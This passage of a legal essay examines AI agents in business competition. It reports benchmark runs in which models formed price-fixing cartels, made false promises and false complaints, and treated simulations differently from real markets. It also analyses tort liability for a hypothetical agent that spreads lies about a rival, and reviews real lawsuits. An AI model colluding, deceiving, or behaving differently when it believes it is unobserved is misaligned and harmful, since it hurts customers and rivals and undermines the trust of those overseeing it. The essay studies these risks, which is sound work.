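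The $2.15 minimum harmed customers, who would have paid at least 65 cents above the wholesale price for every bottle. Sol's one-cent cut helped them slightly. Suppose the three machines each sold 20 bottles a day at $2.15, each earning $13 above the wholesale cost. An agent that charged $2.14 and took all 60 sales would earn $38.40. The others could win back their customers only by cutting their own prices, and repeated cuts would push the price toward $1.50. Cartels often fail for this reason, and the law does not help them survive.

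Opus 5 might object that Sol deceived it. If Sol proposed the minimum while already planning to undercut it, its promise was false from the start, and Opus 5 lost sales by relying on it. Between human firms, this would still be a poor basis for a lawsuit, because Opus 5 would be asking for profits it expected from overcharging customers under an illegal agreement. Courts generally don't award such profits to a cartel member. A separate fraud, such as stealing goods that a competitor had paid for, would still be unlawful even if both firms belonged to a cartel.

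A count of broken agreements is therefore a poor measure of wrongs to competitors. Opus 5 broke 11, but customers might have paid more if it had kept them. The count still matters because Opus 5 planned to break some of its promises while it was negotiating, and an agent that makes false promises to a fellow cartel member may also make them to a supplier or to its own principal.

Sol's complaint about Opus 5 is harder to classify. The complaint was accurate about the price, since Opus 5 had charged less than $2.15. But Sol was asking management to punish a competitor for cutting its price, and the agreement Sol was trying to enforce was unlawful. Similarly, a laundry that asked a trade association to expel a member for undercutting an agreed price would be trying to enforce a cartel, even if everything it said were true.

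Whether a company may threaten a price war also depends on the threat's purpose. It may tell a rival that it will match any discount, because it is allowed to match discounts. But Opus 4.8 told Eastport to restore its "benchmark prices" and promised to hold its own prices there too, which was an offer to stop competing on price if Eastport did the same.

### Would agents do this in a real business?

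The models often recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated, and Opus 4.8 asked whether "this sim" allowed price coordination. Someone who bluffs at poker may still be honest about their taxes, and a model could likewise behave differently when real people could lose money. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied in Inc. Russia that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

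His reply justifies caution, but it does not show that models would collude in real markets. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* comes closer to testing this by having AI agents start real businesses and compete for the highest profit. The businesses it lists include Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales and lost $503, and Exhibit Volume, which had made no sales. Businesses this small have few customers to steal, so they are a weak test of how agents treat rivals.

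The instruction to do whatever it takes may also have encouraged misconduct. A sensible employer would also tell the agent to obey the law, but Vending-Bench does not show how much that would help. The Harvard researchers avoided telling agents to break rules, but they did not tell them to follow any. Ye and Steinhardt did tell their agents to follow the rules, but the agents that often disobeyed were ones they had trained on harmful material. A firm cannot learn from these experiments how an ordinary model would behave if told to win customers honestly.

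The instruction to win doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because different models responded differently to the same test. Opus 5.5 refused to form cartels, although it had the same reason to form them as Opus 5. Fable 5 joined cartels but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that a model's limits might depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it would do. If so, agents may be least reliable at avoiding quiet agreements and small lies, which competitors will also find hardest to prove.

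Courts and regulators might deter some of these acts. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was "risky and probably against the rules," which suggests that a credible penalty could change what such a model does. But Ye and Steinhardt found that bad agents could abuse simple enforcement by making false reports. Checking each report before acting on it helped, though a false accuser could try again. Removing any agent that made a false report deterred abuse but also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

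Their most consistent design gives every agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If an agent has made v accurate reports and f false ones, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + ... + f)),

where k sets how severely the system treats false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report cuts the score to 1/3, and the agent needs six accurate reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports it needs 18. The agent stays in the market, but its accusations count for less. This design ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested. A similar system might have discouraged false accusations in the Arena, but it would not have caught a cartel that all the agents were happy to keep quiet about.

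The number of games is also small. After the Fable 5 games, Andon Labs ran 24 more business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test). The results suggest a difference between the models but do not establish one.

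Comparing one Arena round with another is even less reliable, because the opponents also changed and a cartel needs at least two members. Opus 5 faced an opponent that proposed a price agreement, while Opus 5.5 faced two models that did not collude. The 30 or so refusals make it unlikely that Opus 5.5 lacked an opportunity to collude, but four games cannot show how it would respond to a more persistent competitor.

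Developers' own evidence can look very different. In July, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, according to TechFeed. That claim and the Vending-Bench results can both be true, because a developer may test a model on thousands of varied tasks, most of which offer no gain from lying, while Andon Labs puts it in a market where a false quote can save money every week.

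Even a low rate of lying can also produce several lies when an agent sends many messages. A model that lied in one message in 1,000 would still tell three to six lies in a typical Vending-Bench run. Those lies would do more damage if they clustered in price negotiations, where the model has the most to gain. A laundry choosing an agent to compete with B would need to know how often that agent lies to suppliers and restaurants when a lie would win the business.

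## Who is liable when an AI agent interferes with a rival's business?

Suppose B has won 12 restaurant customers from A, and A's owner tells his AI agent, "Win back our customers." The agent emails all 12, falsely claiming that B's detergent has given diners chemical burns and that the city is investigating. Nine restaurants return to A within a week, and nobody at A has read the emails.

If a salesman had made up the story, B would have a straightforward case. The salesman would be liable for injurious falsehood because he knew the story was false. A would generally be liable too, because the salesman lied while doing his job, and B would not have to show what the owner knew. But software has no legal duties and nobody can sue it, so B has to find a person or firm responsible for the lie.

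### What does the owner have to intend?

Tortious interference is an intentional tort, but intent has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Under the Second Restatement, a person intends a result if he wants it or knows it is substantially certain to follow from what he does. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in the Korean radar case, so the losing bidder's representative did not have to show that Loral wanted to hurt it. Carelessness is not enough, even if the harm was easy to foresee.

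A's owner clearly intended the restaurants to leave B, as any competitor would. This case differs from ordinary competition because the agent made a false statement. To prove injurious falsehood, B must also show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the owner did not know what the agent had written. The agent may have had access to the facts, but the law does not treat it as a person who can know things. If a court considers the owner and the agent separately, it may find that nobody committed the tort.

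B might do better with a defamation claim, which requires only carelessness. B could argue that the owner was careless to let software make accusations that no one had read.

B might also argue that the owner knew his agent was substantially certain to invent something about B, even if he didn't know what. Suppose tests show that the agent invents something about a competitor in one email out of 1,000, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one invention is about 1 percent in 12 emails but more than 99 percent in 5,000. An owner who has read the test results and still sends 5,000 emails about B has close to the knowledge the law requires. B would still have to show that it lost a customer because of a false email.

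The agent's developer can make a similar prediction about all its clients together. If 10,000 firms each send one such email, a lie will almost certainly harm at least one rival, but the developer cannot tell which one. Under a comment in the Third Restatement of Torts, courts should apply the substantial-certainty test only when the harm will fall on a particular victim or a small group in one area. Without that limit, a carmaker would be treated as intending every fatal crash it can predict statistically.

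### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued a developer, alleging that the developer had the required knowledge and intent. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability-benefits lawsuit against the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any further claims over her policy. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she couldn't.

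Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). The complaint alleges that Dela Torre gave ChatGPT her lawyer's reply and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied. She then added Nippon to a new lawsuit she had brought against two other companies.

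Published counts of Dela Torre's filings differ. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages In Unauthorized Practice Of Law* gives 58 in the second lawsuit. The complaint lists 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit and 14 requests for the judge to accept certain facts without proof. That makes 58, but one document is on both lists, so the correct number is 57. She also filed 30 papers in the first lawsuit after her motion to reopen it, for a total of 87. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, puts the total at "over 60," which is accurate but understates the total.

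Under Illinois law, Nippon must prove that it had a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it and intentionally induced a breach without justification, and that the breach caused a loss. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT. To show intent, it alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that ChatGPT therefore helped her break the settlement. Nippon is asking for $300,000 in compensation, mostly for legal costs, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also accuses OpenAI of aiding an abuse of process and practicing law without a license.

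In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. "ChatGPT is not a person," it wrote in a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. It also argued that ChatGPT generates text by predicting words, and so "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" to interfere with a contract.

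Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. As Kalish describes the brief, Nippon argued that a company is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. After agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and "going to extreme lengths" to reach it. Nippon later argued that this description contradicts OpenAI's account of ChatGPT as a word predictor.

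The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because engineers often describe software as if it had goals without meaning that it has legal intent, and because agents that hack into another company behave very differently from a chatbot that answers one user's questions. But OpenAI's statements make it harder to argue that no software it builds could behave as if it had a purpose.

More seriously, Nippon's claim about knowledge treats a company as knowing whatever its users type. OpenAI would then know about every contract anyone has pasted into ChatGPT, and an email provider would know about every contract its customers have attached. Monitoring software can scan a chat without any employee seeing it, and the complaint names no employee who read Dela Torre's.

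The claim about intent also has a gap, because wanting people to keep using a chatbot is different from wanting them to break their settlements. Nippon cites *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about a program that played the game World of Warcraft for people while they were away. The game's terms banned such programs, and the seller knew it. Even so, the Ninth Circuit sent the interference claim back for trial rather than holding the seller liable. Few conversations with ChatGPT end in a breach of contract, so it is harder to infer that OpenAI meant to cause one than it was to infer intent in *MDY*.

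OpenAI can also argue that it didn't induce Dela Torre to do anything, because she wanted to reopen her case before she consulted ChatGPT. Nippon can answer that simple encouragement may count as inducement under the Restatement, and that Dela Torre could not have filed so many papers without ChatGPT. The lawsuit was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026.

OpenAI does not compete with Nippon, so the competitor's privilege is not at issue in the case. A victory for OpenAI might not help A's owner, because a court could accept that software has no knowledge and still hold a person who uses it to pursue a rival's customers responsible for what it does.

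### Learning of the interference from a letter

Even a developer that does not read its users' chats presumably reads the letters it receives. Suppose B hears about the story from a chef and writes to A, enclosing a letter from the city that says no investigation exists. If A's owner then lets the agent keep sending the emails, he does so knowing that they are false and that they are driving away B's customers. B would have a much stronger claim for the loss of any restaurant that left afterward, but the letter would not prove what the owner knew when the first nine restaurants switched.

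B could send the same letter to the developer. But the developer would have only B's account and documents to rely on, and a dishonest competitor could send a false complaint to get A's agent shut down. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents abused a reporting system in this way. Making developers liable as soon as they received a complaint would give them a reason to cut off agents that had done nothing wrong.

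*Reddit v. Anthropic* raises the related question of whether a company that collects data automatically knows about the contracts it may be interfering with. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude, and its claims include tortious interference with contract. A company whose software copies pages from millions of websites may not know what each site has agreed with its users, but this is harder to argue once a site has objected. Reddit alleged in its complaint that Anthropic's bots kept coming back after Anthropic had said it was blocking them.

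Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to the California state courts in March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. A state judge in San Francisco therefore has to deal with the interference claim. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its copyright argument there in August. If that argument succeeds, the court will not need to decide what Anthropic knew.

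### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court may also have to decide who acted when an agent did something. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the web browser Comet, which has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon objected and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal hacking law) and a similar California statute.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a court order that applies before trial) against Perplexity. She found that Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the permission customers had given the assistant did not matter. The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

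The Ninth Circuit overturned an earlier ruling for Amazon on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, found that Amazon was unlikely to win. The federal statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and Smith read that word to mean a person. However advanced Perplexity's assistant was, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. The software's design supported this conclusion, because information from the screen passed through the customer's own device. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief on the point, notes that the court did not need to decide whether an AI system can have intent.

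Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit's ruling the first federal appeals court decision on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reads the ruling as giving developers some protection. However, the court limited its decision. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes Judge Smith as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant did.

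One of Smith's reasons would also matter little in a tort case. The hacking law is a criminal statute, and courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. Smith was concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent, but B only wants A to compensate B for lost customers.

Amazon's lawsuit continues in the trial court, and Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might now sue the shoppers themselves. He also suggests that a company that does more to run its customers' agents could become the legally responsible party, although nobody knows how much more it would have to do.

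Treating an agent as a tool protects its developer from liability but exposes its user to it. If A's agent is A's tool, then A sent the emails about chemical burns, just as if its owner had typed them. But Smith's reasoning would not establish that A knew they were false. Perplexity's customers had told the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas A's owner had not told his agent to say anything about safety.

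### If the agent were a salesman

One solution is to make A liable for its agent as it would be for an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for torts that employees commit while doing their jobs, even if the employer forbade them. A's agent was trying to win customers, which was its job. A chose the agent, could have read its emails before they went out, and gained nine restaurants from its lie. If A were liable for salesmen but not for software, it would have a reason to give its riskiest sales work to software.

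Agency law does not fit AI agents neatly. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, and computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Vicarious liability also normally requires the employee to have committed a tort, and software can't commit one.

A court could get around this by asking whether a salesman who did the same thing would have committed a tort. That test works for the invented burns. But suppose the agent had read an accurate report about a laundry with the same name in another state and confused it with B. A salesman who honestly made that mistake would not be liable for injurious falsehood, so the court would need to know whether the agent's story was closer to a lie or a mistake.

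A Canadian tribunal avoided this difficulty in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. He had claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires only carelessness, so the tribunal did not have to decide what, if anything, the chatbot knew.

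### Judging the conduct instead of the mind

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would extend that approach to torts that require intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), they argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so people could use AI to escape liability that depends on intent. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI agents by objective standards. A court could presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care. Either way, the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the agent would be responsible.

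Under this approach B would probably win. Restaurants that hear about chemical burns will predictably change laundries, so the court would presume that the agent intended the interference. A careful firm would also have checked such a serious accusation before sending it. The developer might be liable as well if it left out a reasonable safeguard, such as requiring the agent to have a source for any factual claim about a competitor.

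B could probably also win if the agent had only confused two laundries, since A had no check in place to catch the error. A would then be worse off than if its salesman had made the same mistake. Ayres and Balkin's discussion of defamation gives a reason for treating the two differently. They argue that courts consider a speaker's state of mind partly to keep people from being too afraid of lawsuits to speak, and that a program cannot feel that fear.

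If every error about a competitor could lead to a lawsuit, A's owner might forbid the agent to mention B at all, and restaurants would lose accurate comparisons along with the false ones. This loss seems tolerable when the agent accuses B of injuring people, because A can easily check such a claim. It is harder to justify when the agent misquotes one of B's prices by a few dollars.

### Looking for signs of intent

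Another approach is to infer intent from what the agent did, as juries already do with people. Nippon's brief cites Gervais and Nay's 2026 paper *The Phantom Agent*, which finds that AI agents show behavior the law traditionally associates with intent. Kalish lists persistence, adaptation, and strategizing without human correction as examples. OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

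OpenAI's reply leaves out part of the legal definition of intent. A person can intend a result he doesn't want if he knows it is substantially certain. But persistence does not prove knowledge. A thermostat keeps adjusting the heat until a room is warm, and nobody thinks it knows anything. Strategic behavior is better evidence of knowledge, particularly if the agent changes what it says to suit the listener.

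Suppose A's records show that the agent first offered discounts, which the restaurants ignored. It then told one chef about the burns, and he switched the same day, so it sent the story to the other 11. When another chef asked for proof, it made up a case number. The agent's persistence and adaptation show that it was pursuing customers, which B could have proved from the owner's order. The invented case number matters more because it suggests that the story was a lie. A clean inspection report on B in the text the agent was working from would suggest the same. Andon Labs applied the same kind of test to false prices in its vending experiments.

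If the agent had confused two laundries, it would probably have answered the chef with the report about the other one. By examining the agent's behavior, a court could treat a mistake more leniently than a lie, as it would for a salesman. But B would need A's records to prove any of this, and probably an expert to interpret them.

Evidence of the agent's intent would not by itself make A liable, because a court would still need a reason to attribute that intent to A. Vicarious liability would make A answerable for the agent, and the court could then use the agent's behavior to help decide whether the agent had lied.

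The table shows whether B would win a claim for injurious falsehood under each approach, assuming the owner did not know what the agent was writing.

| Approach | The agent invented the burns | The agent confused B with another laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's own knowledge counts | No | No |
| A is liable as for a salesman | Yes, if a court treats the story as a lie | No |
| Objective standards | Yes | Probably, because A had no check |
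| Behavioral signs, attributed to A | Yes, if the records support it | Probably not |

### What the owner and the agent told each other

The owner's messages to the agent may show that he knew more than he admits. "Win back our customers" neither permits lying nor forbids it. Suppose, though, that the agent had replied, "I could raise safety concerns about B," and the owner had answered, "Whatever works." He would have known that the agent was about to make accusations and shown no interest in whether they were true. B could call that reckless.

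Messages sent afterward matter too. If the agent reported that nine restaurants had returned after hearing about the burns, and the owner knew the story was false but kept their business, B could argue that the owner had ratified the lie. To ratify an act is to accept it after someone else has done it on your behalf, and the law then treats you as having authorized it from the start. It is uncertain whether a court would apply this rule to software.

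If the owner had instead told the agent never to make claims about competitors and had read a sample of its emails each week, he would have done little wrong himself. B would then have to rely on vicarious liability or argue that A should have checked every email.

A rule that considered only these messages would distinguish careful owners from reckless ones, but it would also reward an owner who gave a vague order and asked no questions. Courts sometimes limit this problem by treating a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it, but they generally require proof that he suspected the truth. An owner who switched off the agent's reports because he was worried about what they would show might therefore be liable, while an owner who never thought to read them might not.

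## Does the test still work at superhuman speed and scale?

If courts held a company responsible for its AI agent as they would for a salesman, they would judge the agent's conduct under section 768 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a court considers what means a competitor used, but not how often or how fast it used them. This mattered little when a salesman could visit only a few customers a day and a lawyer could draft only a few complaints a month, because those limits gave rivals some protection. AI agents don't have those limits, so rivals would lose that protection.

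### Forty offers before breakfast

At 5 a.m., A's agent emails all 40 of B's restaurant customers an honest offer of $850 a month, which is $150 less than they pay B. Most of the restaurants use purchasing software, which accepts by 5:15, and when B's owner wakes at six, B has no customers left.

B has no claim, because the restaurants were free to leave and making 40 honest offers is as proper as making one. Sending many messages does not automatically wrong the recipients either. In the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer had sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 company addresses, criticizing Intel's employment practices and suggesting that employees consider working elsewhere. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property. The court ruled for the engineer because Intel's computers had worked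 normally throughout. It added that emails could still support other claims, including interference, if their contents were wrongful.

A salesman making four visits a day would need two working weeks to reach 40 restaurants. B would hear about him from the first few chefs and could cut its own price. The argument from customers' rights does not depend on this delay, because each restaurant chooses freely however fast the offers arrive. But the argument from customers' savings partly depends on it, since buyers get the best price when both sellers have a chance to bid.

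If the restaurants can still leave at any time, speed helps them, because B can email them at 6:05 offering $830 and they may be back by lunch. But suppose A's offer was open for only 15 minutes and required a one-year contract. Each restaurant would pay $20 a month more than B would have charged, or $9,600 in total for all of them over the year. B could not safely ask them to switch back, because it would be inducing a breach of contract. A firm that can sign everyone up before its rival wakes therefore gains an advantage that doesn't come from offering better or cheaper laundry service.

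### A hundred thousand price checks a day

A's agent has to know B's prices before it can undercut them. A person checking prices in a shop takes up floor space and eventually leaves, but software can check every second. In 2000, a federal judge in California had to decide whether this kind of automated checking was a tort.

*eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (Whyte, 2000) concerned Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees that let shoppers compare listings from more than 100 auction sites. Its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, or slightly more than once a second. The two companies could not agree on a license, and eBay blocked 169 internet addresses it thought Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its queries through other people's servers.

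eBay compared the queries to an army of 100,000 robots entering a store every day to check prices. Whyte thought the comparison misleading, because Bidder's Edge made less than 2 percent of the requests eBay received. In a store, the robots would be fewer than two in every 100 visitors, and the customers would not even see them. He still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, mainly because other companies would copy it if he did not, and together they could slow eBay's system or crash it.

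Suppose B's booking site has 30 percent of its capacity to spare and each competitor's agent uses 1.5 percent of the total. Twenty agents would use up all the spare capacity, although none would cause trouble alone. A test applied only to A's queries would not account for the combined load.

Whyte also wrote that Bidder's Edge had no right to use even a small part of eBay's computers. In Hamidi's case, the Supreme Court of California rejected that as a complete statement of the law. An owner must show that the unwanted contact harmed or threatened to harm its system, and the court read Whyte's decision as resting on the threat that others would imitate Bidder's Edge. It contrasted Hamidi's emails with those of commercial advertisers, two of whom had allegedly sent more than 60 million and 92 million messages within months. Quantity therefore counts as evidence of harm in California. If B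 proves such a trespass, B can also base an interference claim on it, because the trespass is an independently wrongful act.

This rule fits the reasons for allowing competition fairly well, since buyers benefit when sellers watch each other's prices but not when a booking page crashes. However, a site owner may complain about the load when it really objects to the price comparison. eBay had wanted Bidder's Edge to search only when a shopper made a query, which would have reduced the load. A's agent could likewise look up B's price when a restaurant requests a quote, instead of checking every second. But once most firms have agents, nearly any site owner can predict that other agents will imitate the first. Courts will need evidence for that prediction, or the requirement of harm will rule out few claims.

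### Lawsuits by the hundred

The common-law torts of wrongful civil proceedings and abuse of process deal with lawsuits one at a time, but antitrust courts have developed a separate rule for a series of them.

The rule is an exception to the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which generally protects people from liability under statutes such as the Sherman Act when they petition the government, including the courts, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. The doctrine does not protect sham petitions. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court let a claim proceed against trucking companies that had allegedly started proceedings against their competitors whether or not the cases had merit.

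The Court seemed stricter in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). Columbia had sued a hotel business that rented films to its guests, which replied that the suit was a sham. The Court held that judges may examine a litigant's motive only if the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could have expected to win. It found that Columbia's suit, though unsuccessful, was not baseless.

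Kozinski (1994), in *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council*, had to reconcile these decisions in a case involving an early form of automation. A contractor that hired nonunion workers alleged that unions were trying to drive it out of Northern California with lawsuits, grievances and protests against its permits. A union official had reportedly described a computer system that would automatically protest every permit sought by a known nonunion contractor, however small the job.

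Kozinski applied the strict test only to single lawsuits. A few suits in a long series may succeed by chance, so for a series he asked whether the litigant had "a policy of starting legal proceedings without regard to the merits" to injure a rival. The contractor still lost on this point because the unions had won 15 of the 29 lawsuits.

Nobody has settled how many suits make a series. In *Relevant Group, LLC v. Nourmand*, a hotel developer complained that the owner of a nearby club had used California's environmental law to obstruct four of its projects. The developer counted 20 objections, appeals and petitions, but Smith (2024) counted four proceedings, one for each project, and applied the strict test rather than the series test. He thought it "a feature rather than a bug" that courts seldom use the series test, since cases with 29 lawsuits are rare. The Ninth Circuit (2025) also refused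 to apply the series test in a dispute over a hotel redevelopment, although the unions had challenged other projects too.

Other courts might not apply a separate test to a series of lawsuits. Russell (2021) counted five federal circuits that treat a series differently from a single suit and two that do not. *9th Circuit Reaffirms Expansive First Amendment Petition Rights in Real Estate Lawsuit* (London, Mulligan and Richardson, 2024) identifies the two as the First and Seventh Circuits.

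Smith's remark depends on lawsuits being expensive. If a complaint costs $10,000 to prepare, 29 cost $290,000, and few firms will spend that to annoy a competitor. If an agent can prepare each one for $20, the total is $580. One person using ChatGPT produced 87 filings in the dispute that led Nippon Life to sue OpenAI.

An agent can also make sure that no complaint is baseless. A litigant needs only a reasonable belief that a claim has some chance of succeeding, and an agent could search the city's noise, parking and wastewater rules until it found grounds for 300 complaints against B that met this standard. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of succeeding and costs B $1,000 to answer. B will probably defeat about 240 of them, but will spend $300,000 answering all 300. A judge in Boston or Chicago applying the strict test would never consider A's motive. In San Francisco, B could point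 to the low success rate and to whatever A had told its agent to do.

None of the arguments for competition justifies this campaign. A isn't offering the restaurants anything, and B's costs rise without any improvement in linen service. The law tolerates the campaign to keep the courts open to people with real grievances, and a test that treated every persistent litigant as a harasser would hurt those people too. Kozinski's test protects them better than a limit on the number of filings would, because it penalizes indifference to the merits.

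### Copying before the costs are recovered

Copying a competitor's product is generally proper if no patent, copyright or trade secret protects it. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), where the speed of copying mattered. During the First World War, International News Service took the AP's reports from public bulletin boards and early newspapers in eastern cities and telegraphed them to its customers in the West. Justice Pitney observed that the telegraph was faster than the rotation of the earth, so western papers could print the copied news at least as early as the AP's members there.

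Pitney held that the AP had a limited right against its competitor, which had to wait until the news had lost its commercial value before using it. Justice Brandeis dissented because he thought that published facts are free for everyone to use, and that a court could not properly investigate what limits a right in news would need.

Later judges mostly sided with Brandeis. In *Cheney Brothers v. Doris Silk Corp.* (1929), a silk maker introduced many new patterns each season, and only about one in five sold well. A competitor copied one of the successful patterns and sold it for less. Judge Learned Hand saw the hardship but refused to extend the news case to silk. In 1938 the Supreme Court ended the general federal common law that Pitney had relied on. A federal appeals court kept a small part of Pitney's rule in *National Basketball Association v. Motorola* (1997). It applies when competitors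 copy costly, time-sensitive information so freely that nobody would keep producing it. The NBA lost because Motorola had paid its own people to follow the games and report the scores.

Florida tried to ban a fast method of copying in which a boat builder makes a mold directly from a competitor's hull instead of designing its own hull. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989) because federal patent law leaves unpatented designs open to copying.

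These decisions are easier to accept if copying takes a while. Suppose B spends $12,000 developing a service that predicts how many tablecloths each restaurant will need, and the service earns it an extra $2,000 a month until A offers the same thing. If A needs eight months to build its own version, B earns $16,000, which is more than it spent. If A's agent studies the service and builds a version in a week, B earns about $500 and would have done better to wait for someone else to develop the service first.

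The rights argument is unaffected, because B still has its service and never had a right to be the only one offering it. The welfare argument is less clear, because restaurants save money immediately but lose the ideas that laundries will no longer pay to develop. Judges are badly placed to weigh that gain against that loss, since the right period of protection might be a week for a menu and several years for a machine. Legislatures can set such periods, but a patent often takes about two years to obtain and would not cover most small improvements. Of the human limits discussed here, the slowness of copying may be the hardest for the law to replace.

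### Outtalking the competition

A's agent could also win customers by persuading them better than anyone B can hire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

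In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further still. Many of the debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but still could not match it. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

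The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It answered in less than a second, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

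The results may not carry over fully to selling laundry services. The experiments tested political opinions and small donations instead of purchases, and experienced salespeople might do better than debaters. Chefs also know a good deal about their linen, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

Under the improper-means test, honest persuasion is lawful however skillful it is. The test assumes that a customer can weigh what he hears, or at least notice when something sounds wrong. Suppose A's agent makes 37 claims to a chef and three are mistaken. The agent has not lied, so fraud law probably does not apply, and the chef is unlikely to spot the three errors. His choice is still free in that nobody threatened or deliberately deceived him. But A cannot confidently say that it won his business by offering better service, especially if B's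 owner, typing at human speed, had the stronger case.

Time partly solves this problem. When the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A chef whose contract lets him leave at any time can change his mind as the effect fades and he sees A's tablecloths, but one who signed for a year during the conversation has to keep paying. A short cancellation period would protect customers without requiring a court to decide how persuasive a salesman may be. It would also reduce the advantage of sending 15-minute offers before dawn.

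### Lies too small to sue over

When an agent does use improper means, the definition works at any scale, because the thousandth lie is as improper as the first. But the right to sue is worth little to a rival whose loss is smaller than the cost of suing.

The following figures are invented. B earns a profit of $100 a month on each of the 40 restaurants it supplies, or $48,000 a year. Over the year, A's agent sends the restaurants 1,500 small falsehoods, for example that B's vans are running late or that B is about to raise its prices. After each one, a restaurant moves some orders to A for a week or two, which costs B an average of $30. These losses total $45,000, which leaves B a profit of $3,000 for the year, so it will probably close.

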